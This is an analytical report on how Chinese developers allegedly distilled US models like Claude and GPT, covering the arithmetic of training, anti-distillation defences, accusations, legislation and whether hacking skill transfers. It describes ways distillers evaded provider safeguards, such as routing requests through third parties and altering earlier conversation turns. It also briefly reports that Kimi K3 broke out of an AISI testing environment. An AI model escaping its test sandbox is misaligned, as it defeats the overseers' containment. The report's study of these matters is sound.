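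Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger share of training costs, and a teacher model can't do it for the student model, which has to learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or 5.3 million attempts in total. At an assumed average of 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 27 billion tokens during training. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

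According to Lambert, generating attempts accounts for most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning. Distillation through an API saves computing power in other parts of training, because the teacher model's owner supplies the chips that generate the training examples. CNAS and Interconnects consider this especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of chips.

### How much text a student needs

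Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It did not say how long the exchanges were. If each had 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the total would be:

**16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens**

**16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens**

DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this is about 0.2 to 1.1 percent of that amount. Lambert assumes longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, or up to 2.7 percent.

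Developers use text like this mainly for fine-tuning, which needs far less of it than pre-training, so a comparison with pre-training data makes the share look misleadingly small. CNAS cites Epoch AI's estimate that R1's whole fine-tuning set had 6.4 billion tokens and Olmo 3's had 20 billion. Even the low estimate of 32 billion is five times R1's set. Splitting Lambert's estimate evenly gives each company about 8 to 21 times as much as R1's set, which is roughly one order of magnitude. CNAS overstates this when it says each company's share would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude".

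These totals also overstate how much text the student is trained on. Developers throw away wrong or repetitive answers, and Lambert says that most distillation uses a model to process existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones.

A few billion tokens can matter because the student already has broad knowledge from pre-training and only needs examples of how to apply it, such as by checking its work before it answers. Good examples also help with reinforcement learning, for a reason that is visible in the formula DeepSeek used for R1. The student makes 16 attempts at each question, and attempt i receives the score

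**A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards**

where r_i is the attempt's reward. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 16 attempts fail in the same way, none is better than the average and the student learns nothing from the question.

A student model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so reinforcement learning on such problems wastes nearly all the computing power it uses. If distillation raises the model's success rate to just 5 percent, that chance rises to 56 percent, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further.

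Experiments on small models support this explanation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by both in sequence. Reinforcement learning usually beat distillation, and the combination beat both. Distillation did more to increase the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many tries, while reinforcement learning did more to increase the number it solved on the first try.

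This seems to contradict DeepSeek's finding that distillation works better for small models. The choice of teacher may explain the difference. DeepSeek's students learned from R1, which has 671 billion weights, while most of the students in the newer experiments learned from a model with 14 billion. A student probably gains more from imitation if its teacher is much more capable.

CNAS and Lambert disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. CNAS thinks the gains compound, because a better student model gets more out of reinforcement learning and then produces better data for its successor. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field, and that its overall effect is shrinking because so much of a model's skill now comes from reinforcement learning. He also warns that a teacher model's output sometimes makes the student worse, and that the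 best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. Lambert builds open models and relies on distillation himself.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute by looking at finished models. Measuring the gain from distillation directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the Chinese base models nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

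### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, assume that a student trained only by distillation always stays behind. In their economic model, the student's quality after n tokens is

**g(n) = q_max − k / n^t**

where q_max is a ceiling below the teacher's quality, and k and t (between 0 and 1) describe how efficiently the student learns. Each extra token helps less than the last. If t is 0.5, for example, the developer needs four times as many tokens to halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. The authors justify the ceiling by arguing that imitation can't create information that the teacher doesn't have.

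That argument holds for pure imitation, but developers rarely rely on imitation alone. If a teacher solves 60 percent of a set of problems and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student learns from answers that are better than the teacher's average, because the program that checks them has added information. A developer can also combine several teachers with different strengths. With reinforcement learning, the student can even find solutions that no teacher has written.

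*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) states that distilled models have sometimes overtaken their teachers. Lambert's example is a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus. But Anthropic could use unreleased models as teachers and see everything about them, which an outsider can't.

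An outsider also starts later, because it can't begin copying until it has access to the teacher, and it then needs time to collect data and train. Lambert thinks GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out too early for Anthropic's Fable 5 to have been used as a teacher at all. By the time the student catches up, the teacher's developer may have a better model. Distillation can therefore shorten a lag, but a follower that wants to lead also needs strong research and reinforcement learning of its own.

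### Self-distillation, public text and stolen weights

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to improve V3. OpenAI sells tools that let customers train customised versions of its models, and open models, including Olmo 3, are trained on each other's output. Anthropic and CNAS object to large-scale copying without permission, often by companies that the provider doesn't serve. Providers have long banned customers from using their models' output to build competing models, but Lambert says that nobody has acted against smaller developers who broke this rule.

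A model can also pick up another model's traits without deliberate copying. The web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and a developer who collects web pages for pre-training will collect some of it. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from a Chinese model that calls itself Claude. Lambert takes such answers as a sign of training on Claude's reasoning traces, but published conversations could also produce them. Incidental text is a poor substitute for distillation because the developer can't choose the questions and gets few reasoning traces.

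Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, with all its abilities, and needs only enough chips to run it. A distiller instead improves its own model using the teacher's answers, without access to the weights, and the result may be good at some of the teacher's skills and bad at others. But distillation is much harder to prevent than theft, because a provider can secure its weights but has to send answers to its customers.

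### Defences

The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini show customers a summary of a model's reasoning, not the full trace. This withholds the most useful training material but still gives customers some idea of how the model reached its answer. However, in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, Javaheri and colleagues found that a student model trained on the summaries and answers did about as well, after reinforcement learning, as one trained on the full reasoning. They reported this to the companies before publishing.

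Other defences alter the output itself. In the best-known method, antidistillation sampling, the provider shifts the model's choice of words so that the text remains usable but teaches a student badly. Libon and colleagues report that when the method reduced the teacher's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 20 percent, it reduced the student's by about 40 percent. That result assumes a developer who asks each question once and trains on the unaltered replies. Libon and colleagues found that small changes to this assumption can reverse the conclusion about whether the defence works.

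Further training also weakens the method. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. The two weaker settings harmed the student at first, but after reinforcement learning it performed almost as well as a student that had learned from unaltered text, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and no company could sell a model that had lost 86 percent of its performance. Even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much for paying customers.

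These experiments used only mathematics problems and small students, with at most 3 billion weights, so their results may not carry over to large models or to programming. But all the earlier studies that Javaheri and colleagues knew of tested students immediately after distillation. A serious competitor would not work that way, so those studies probably made the defences look better than they are.

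Newer methods try to do less harm to the teacher. Hartman and colleagues found that older ones often leave visible damage, such as nonsense words and endless repetition. Their alternative deletes a few sentences that steer the reasoning, such as one that points out an earlier mistake, and leaves the final answer alone. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a small addition to the teacher that changes its choice of words where a student is easiest to mislead. They report that students imitate the teacher much less well, while the teacher loses almost no quality. But they assume an opponent who trains the student only by imitation, so the results don't show whether the protection would survive reinforcement learning.

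A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that a student model trained on that text may inherit. If it does, the provider can later show where the student's training data came from. A watermark does not stop the copying, and Sen and colleagues cite research showing that watermarks can fail both before and after distillation. It would also do little against a state that keeps the student secret, since the provider would have no text to examine.

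Providers can also look for the customers doing the copying. CNAS lists four kinds of clues: what a customer asks for, who is paying, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. A provider can learn very little from a single question, because a student who asks for every step of a proof looks just like a competitor collecting training data. It can learn more from thousands of similar questions sent by related accounts. Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of detection the most promising defence, but the published cases suggest that providers mostly discover campaigns after the fact. No provider sees every request. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, their requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer.

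A provider that can detect copying can try to punish it. In Sen and colleagues' model, where the risk of discovery grows with the amount of copying, a large enough fine always deters copying completely. They warn that users would suffer from the loss of competition. This result also depends on the copying company wanting to make a profit and having to pay its fines. A laboratory backed by a government may care less about profit, and an American court would struggle to collect fines from it.

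A blunter way for a provider to protect hacking skills is to refuse the whole subject. Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues mention a company report that this defeated one attempt to copy its cyber skills. The safeguards also deny those answers to legitimate security researchers. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview by not putting it on general sale, but Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling API access altogether, because too much of the developer's business depends on those sales.

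## The evidence that Chinese developers distilled US models

American companies and agencies have accused at least eight Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. The accusers usually claim that the developer collected a model's outputs, that it trained its own model on them, and that this training explains why its model is good. A provider can check the first claim against its own logs, but it can't see the training, which happens on the developer's computers.

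### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most American companies had not yet reproduced OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning models. Press reports soon suggested that OpenAI had evidence of copying, according to America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. OpenAI did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that they had not copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, although R1's base model had learned from some chatbot answers on web pages.

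A year later, OpenAI made more specific charges in a memo to a House committee, which TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* dates to 12 February 2026. Just Security quotes the memo's main charges, which are that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation automatically, and that they got around OpenAI's access restrictions by using third-party routers to hide the source of their requests. If the charges are true, DeepSeek collected outputs and meant to train on them. The charges don't establish which DeepSeek model was trained on the outputs or how much it improved.

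### Anthropic's February disclosure

Anthropic gave a much more detailed account on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It traced the 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, a Shanghai company, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in attributing the accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax requests fitted the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

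An employee who uses Claude for ordinary programming could leave similar metadata, so Anthropic also relied on the pattern of requests. It described variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Outsiders cannot check these counts because Anthropic published only an approximation of such a prompt and did not release the logs, the account details or the names of the companies that backed up its findings.

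Some of the requests make sense mainly as a way to collect training material. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, and to grade answers against a set of criteria. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting answers and had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These patterns are good evidence of what the companies intended, though Anthropic did not show that any particular answer ended up in a finished model.

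Anthropic went further and said that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its own figures for DeepSeek give this claim little support. At 2,000 to 10,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges it counted would total 0.3 to 1.5 billion tokens, so they could have supplied only a small part of the 6.4 billion in R1's fine-tuning set. DeepSeek may also have used many more accounts that Anthropic missed, or relied on other companies' models.

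Google also reported a campaign in February involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. CNAS notes that Google did not name those responsible.

### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

In National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), issued on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, said that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying the models are equally good.

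The memorandum mostly promised information and coordination. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the administration planned to warn companies about distillation attempts and help them work together while it explored ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare called this "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten Chinese laboratories.

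In the more detailed joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, StepFun, another Shanghai company, used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding skills of its Step 4 model. They said MiniMax drew on Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software work, and tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also said Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

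The agencies listed the American models and the skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot each allegedly copied, but gave no account numbers, dates of individual queries or samples of text. They may have intelligence they can't publish. They may also have relied on what American AI companies told them, in which case the advisory doesn't independently confirm those companies' claims.

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. But a large campaign shows only that a developer badly wanted the outputs, not how much its model improved.

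Their statement that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns is easier to believe, at least for recent months. The Straits Times reported that US officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Chinese developers have also asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in industry but contain no instruction to distil American models.

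### Anthropic's September figures

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) names them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The new counts were far larger than those from February. Anthropic had also accused Alibaba in June, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, includes that accusation.

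| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
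| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

These figures can't be added together, because the two Alibaba periods overlap, the others differ in length, and not every exchange became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Moonshot may have used the rest only to give customers better answers than its own model could.

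Anthropic's most direct claim about training is that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning, converted the transcripts into fine-tuning data and used that data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic did not publish evidence that would let anyone check this against the finished models.

Z.ai's campaign is the most relevant to hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles. They had the best model from an American company other than Anthropic solve the puzzles, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

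### DeepSeek and the models that came out too late

One passage in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but several of those models did not exist during that period.

| Date | Listed American model | DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
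| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| 24 March 2025 | | Updated V3 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | Updated R1 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2 (experimental version) |
| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The original R1 could have learned from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but from almost nothing else on the list. The updated R1 could also have learned from Claude 3.7 and early versions of Gemini 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before that update, which left almost no time to collect data, train on it and test the result. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came too late for either version of R1.

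The claim about V3 is more plausible if the agencies meant the whole V3 family. V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5, and the final V3.2 came out two months after Sonnet 4.5. But then DeepSeek must have kept collecting outputs well past mid-2025. The agencies may have combined a list of every model DeepSeek queried during 2025 with a narrower finding about R1 and V3.

The list for Moonshot also looks as if nobody checked it carefully. It counts Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image as two models, although the first is a nickname for the second. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets anyone use it, including to train other models.

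OpenAI and Anthropic made separate accusations against DeepSeek, so none of this clears it. But the advisory adds very little to the evidence about the original R1, the model that started the controversy.

### Kimi K3 and five weeks of Fable 5

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it for part of the following weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had at most 37 days to extract the data and train on it.

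Moonshot could have collected enough text in that time. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges over three months, or about 250,000 a day. If the exchanges were the same length as before, that is 0.5 to 2.5 billion tokens a day. If all of it had come from Fable 5, Moonshot could have collected as much text as R1's entire fine-tuning set in 3 to 13 days.

Fine-tuning can also be quick. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours on all the training that followed V3's pre-training, which is less than three hours on the 2,048 chips it used. Kimi K3 is newer and probably needed much more, but a last round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers could have fitted into a few weeks. Pre-training could not have fitted into that time, and a long period of reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning would have been difficult. So Fable 5 could have improved a nearly finished Kimi K3, but it can't be the main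 reason the model is good.

It is doubtful that even this happened. Anthropic said the campaigns in its September findings targeted its Opus models. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic that it described in detail, the vast majority of requests went to Opus. It said that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and that case was presumably Z.ai's failed attempt. This fits Lambert's view that Kimi K3 came out too early.

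The agencies may know about requests that Anthropic didn't see, such as those sent through a cloud provider, or about transcripts that Moonshot bought from resellers. Without such evidence, the older Opus models are much more likely to have been the teachers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot told Chinese media Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation. Lin also reports that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

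### Training described in Chinese papers

The clearest evidence of training comes from Chinese researchers. The Reuters review, published in The Straits Times, covered more than 300 documents, including several papers in which researchers openly say they trained models on the outputs of American models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had GPT-4o mini translate the answers and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

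In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model how to divide programming work among several AI agents.

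These papers leave little doubt that Chinese researchers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, and this evidence doesn't rely on American companies' claims. But the datasets were small, and the papers cover research projects and smaller models, not the flagship models that worry US officials. The researchers also published what they did, so the papers are poor evidence of a secret campaign.

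Some of the research has military connections. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications found that several institutions linked to the Chinese military had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a paper by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China who wanted to make distillation harder to detect. A military laboratory that can distil models itself doesn't have to rely on companies such as DeepSeek to do it.

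### How much of the models' quality distillation explains

People who have seen more of the evidence than the public still disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters anonymously that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work, also speaking anonymously, called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

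CNAS argues that if distillation didn't help, firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" by doing it. It adds that China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, so developers may get training data from American models instead. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. This evidence makes it likely that distillation helps, but does not show that it helps a lot, because a company would also distil if it saved only a few weeks or some money.

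Test results are also inconclusive. CNAS points out that Chinese models do relatively well in programming and science and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, because useful technical skills may be easier to copy, but developers would get the same result by concentrating on the most profitable skills.

SCSP's October study illustrates the problem with a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. It was smallest when the earliest campaign in the advisory was only a few months old, and it widened during the period when, according to the agencies, several companies were distilling on an industrial scale. This doesn't prove that distillation had no effect, because American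 developers may have sped up during that time. SCSP warns that a narrowing gap does not show what caused it, and recognises real Chinese engineering gains.

SCSP also describes the American companies' figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so it is not a separate count.

A better test would be what happens when distillation becomes harder. Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which some distillers had apparently done to extract Claude's reasoning. In late November, Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards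 against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

If that account is right, distillation was saving Z.ai time. But the account comes from one anonymous source, and the report gives no estimate of how much of the delay the safeguards caused. New American limits on overseas computing power took effect on 19 November and may delay GLM-5.5 further. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that same month. This doesn't quite fit the prediction of Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who told Lin that anti-distillation measures would mainly affect such intermediate releases, while limits on computing power would affect flagship models.

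### China's replies and the accusers' interests

China's commerce ministry denied the US accusations the day after the advisory, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Most of the ministry's statement, which Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* quotes at length, defends distillation as a normal practice. The statement did not deny company by company that the six had used American models. Chinese officials had taken a similar position in Chengdu, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

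China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's questions.

The commerce ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). This claim has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. An important difference is that Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic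 does not sell Claude in China and forbids customers to train competing models on its answers without permission.

That difference answers the charge of double standards only if one accepts that developers may set such terms. Tom's Hardware notes that American companies could also be accused of training on pirated books and web articles without permission. The commerce ministry calls the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair and suspects that the distillation allegations serve to justify those restrictions. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the United States has turned a widely accepted technique into a supposed security threat.

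The accusers have a lot to gain, since limits on distillation would protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Anthropic also used its February disclosure to argue for controls on chip exports, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. If people believe that Chinese progress comes from copying, they are less likely to see it as proof that the controls have failed. These interests are a reason to be sceptical of claims about how much of China's progress distillation explains, but a weaker reason to doubt that the collection took place, since three competing companies reported similar activity and OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek.

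### Sanctions and legislation

American law does not clearly forbid distillation. In April, Toner (2026) told senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated it as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen payment cards or login details, which would be a crime whatever the accounts were for.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation by foreign adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

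A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill sets no deadline for the standards.

The US government could act without Congress by putting the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft. Zhou reported that the government had not listed any company over distillation as of mid-October. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to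 suppress Chinese companies.

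## Whether training on a model's outputs passes on hacking skill

Most of the known distillation campaigns collected ordinary programming, reasoning and tool use. Z.ai's hacking puzzles are the main exception. The effect of these campaigns on hacking skill therefore depends on whether a student model gets better at hacking by learning general skills from a teacher, or needs training on hacking examples. If general skills are enough, a provider that refuses every question about cyberattacks still passes on some hacking ability through its programming answers. Otherwise, refusals protect the model's most dangerous capabilities.

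### The argument that hacking skill follows from coding skill

The case for transfer has four steps:

1. Hacking consists largely of reading code, writing programs and planning long tasks.
2. The distillation campaigns collected examples of these skills.
3. Training on the examples makes the student better at them.
4. A model that gets better at them also gets better at hacking, even if nobody trains it to hack.

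The accusations against the Chinese developers support the second step, and the experiments on small models support the third. The fourth is the hardest to establish, and its best support is Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements rather than special training.

But general training can include a lot of hacking material. Moonshot found that security material had ended up in the data and practice tasks for its Kimi models, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Public code collections contain security fixes, and programmers discuss attacks online. A developer without a hacking programme can still train its model on thousands of examples of hacking. A student model trained only on a teacher's programming answers might see far fewer.

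Exploit writing may appear only once a model's general ability is very high, which is another reason not to assume that distillation passes it on. Claude Opus 4.6 was an excellent programmer and good at finding flaws, yet it almost never turned one into a working exploit. A student model slightly less capable than its teacher could therefore inherit most of the teacher's coding skill but almost none of its skill at writing exploits.

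### What filters keep out of the training data

Distillation may not pass on hacking skill, because a distiller can train only on the answers it manages to collect. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and tool use. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so few answers to them would reach the training set. The student model could therefore match its teacher on ordinary tests and still be bad at exploits.

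How much hacking skill is missing depends on which model's outputs are used for training, and a distiller needs only one capable model that answers the requests. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and used other American models for their puzzles instead.

The teacher model also has to have the skill. If Moonshot's main teachers were Opus models, as Anthropic's records suggest, some of them may have had little hacking skill to pass on. Opus 4.6 could not have supplied many good examples of exploit writing even with every filter switched off.

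### Why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits

Kimi K3 is a useful test case because it came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular general tests but built no complete exploit for any of the 41 Chrome flaws in the joint British and American evaluation. There are at least four possible explanations for this gap, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Filtered teachers | The weakness is limited to subjects that the teachers refuse to discuss, and lasts until the student gets hacking examples elsewhere |
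| Too little reinforcement learning | The model is unreliable at long tasks in every field, and more reinforcement learning on the same base model helps a lot |
| Deliberate removal by Moonshot | Moonshot has a stronger internal version, and the public one lacks knowledge of attack methods |
| Under-elicitation by the testers | Scores rise sharply with more attempts, a larger budget or better tools |

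The joint evaluation does not show which of the four explanations is right, because the gap it found would have appeared under any of them. The Decoder thinks it supports the filtering explanation, because the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards and so measured skills that customers can rarely use. But testing without those safeguards shows only what the American models can do.

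Two other findings count against filtering as the main cause. Kimi K3 was also far behind in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and a cyber filter would not remove mathematics. The model had also clearly learned a good deal about attacks. It solved several of Irregular's short technical tasks that involved forging certificates, exploiting browsers and corrupting memory. It adapted published attack techniques to new conditions and built its own tools.

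Irregular concluded that the remaining gap was less in basic security knowledge than in reliability over long tasks and recovery from setbacks. This fits the reinforcement-learning explanation. So does the model's single complete success in ten attempts on the simulated company network. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees about where the model is weak. In *On Kimi K3*, he judges that its post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, was closer to the frontier than its pre-training. He also thinks it is "somewhat distilled" and probably better on tests than in practical use.

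Deliberate removal is the least likely of the four. Kimi K3 came out in July, and Moonshot announced such a step for its successor in October, after China's commerce ministry had proposed its export ban. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Ding and Anderson add that it broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

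Under-elicitation probably explains part of the result. The institutes could run only a selection of their tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, and they limited the length of each ExploitBench attempt. Moonshot later reported a very different score from a test of its own, which also required the model to run code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 33 there, according to Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI who writes for the newsletter AI Under Heaven. If the model's true success rate on ExploitBench had been 33 percent, the probability of 41 failures in a row would have been:

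**(1 − 0.33)^41 ≈ 0.00000007**

Chance therefore can't explain why the two results differ. In Moonshot's test, the model gets a hint and succeeds if any of three attempts works, and Chrome's JavaScript engine may also be a harder target. Kimi K3 could build complete exploits under favourable conditions, so the "no exploits" result on one hard test doesn't show that it is generally unable to build them.

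Moonshot could separate the explanations by training the same base model several times while changing only the hacking examples or the amount of reinforcement learning. Outsiders would then have to test every version with the same tools and budget. In October, Moonshot published a partial version of this experiment, though it did the testing itself.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

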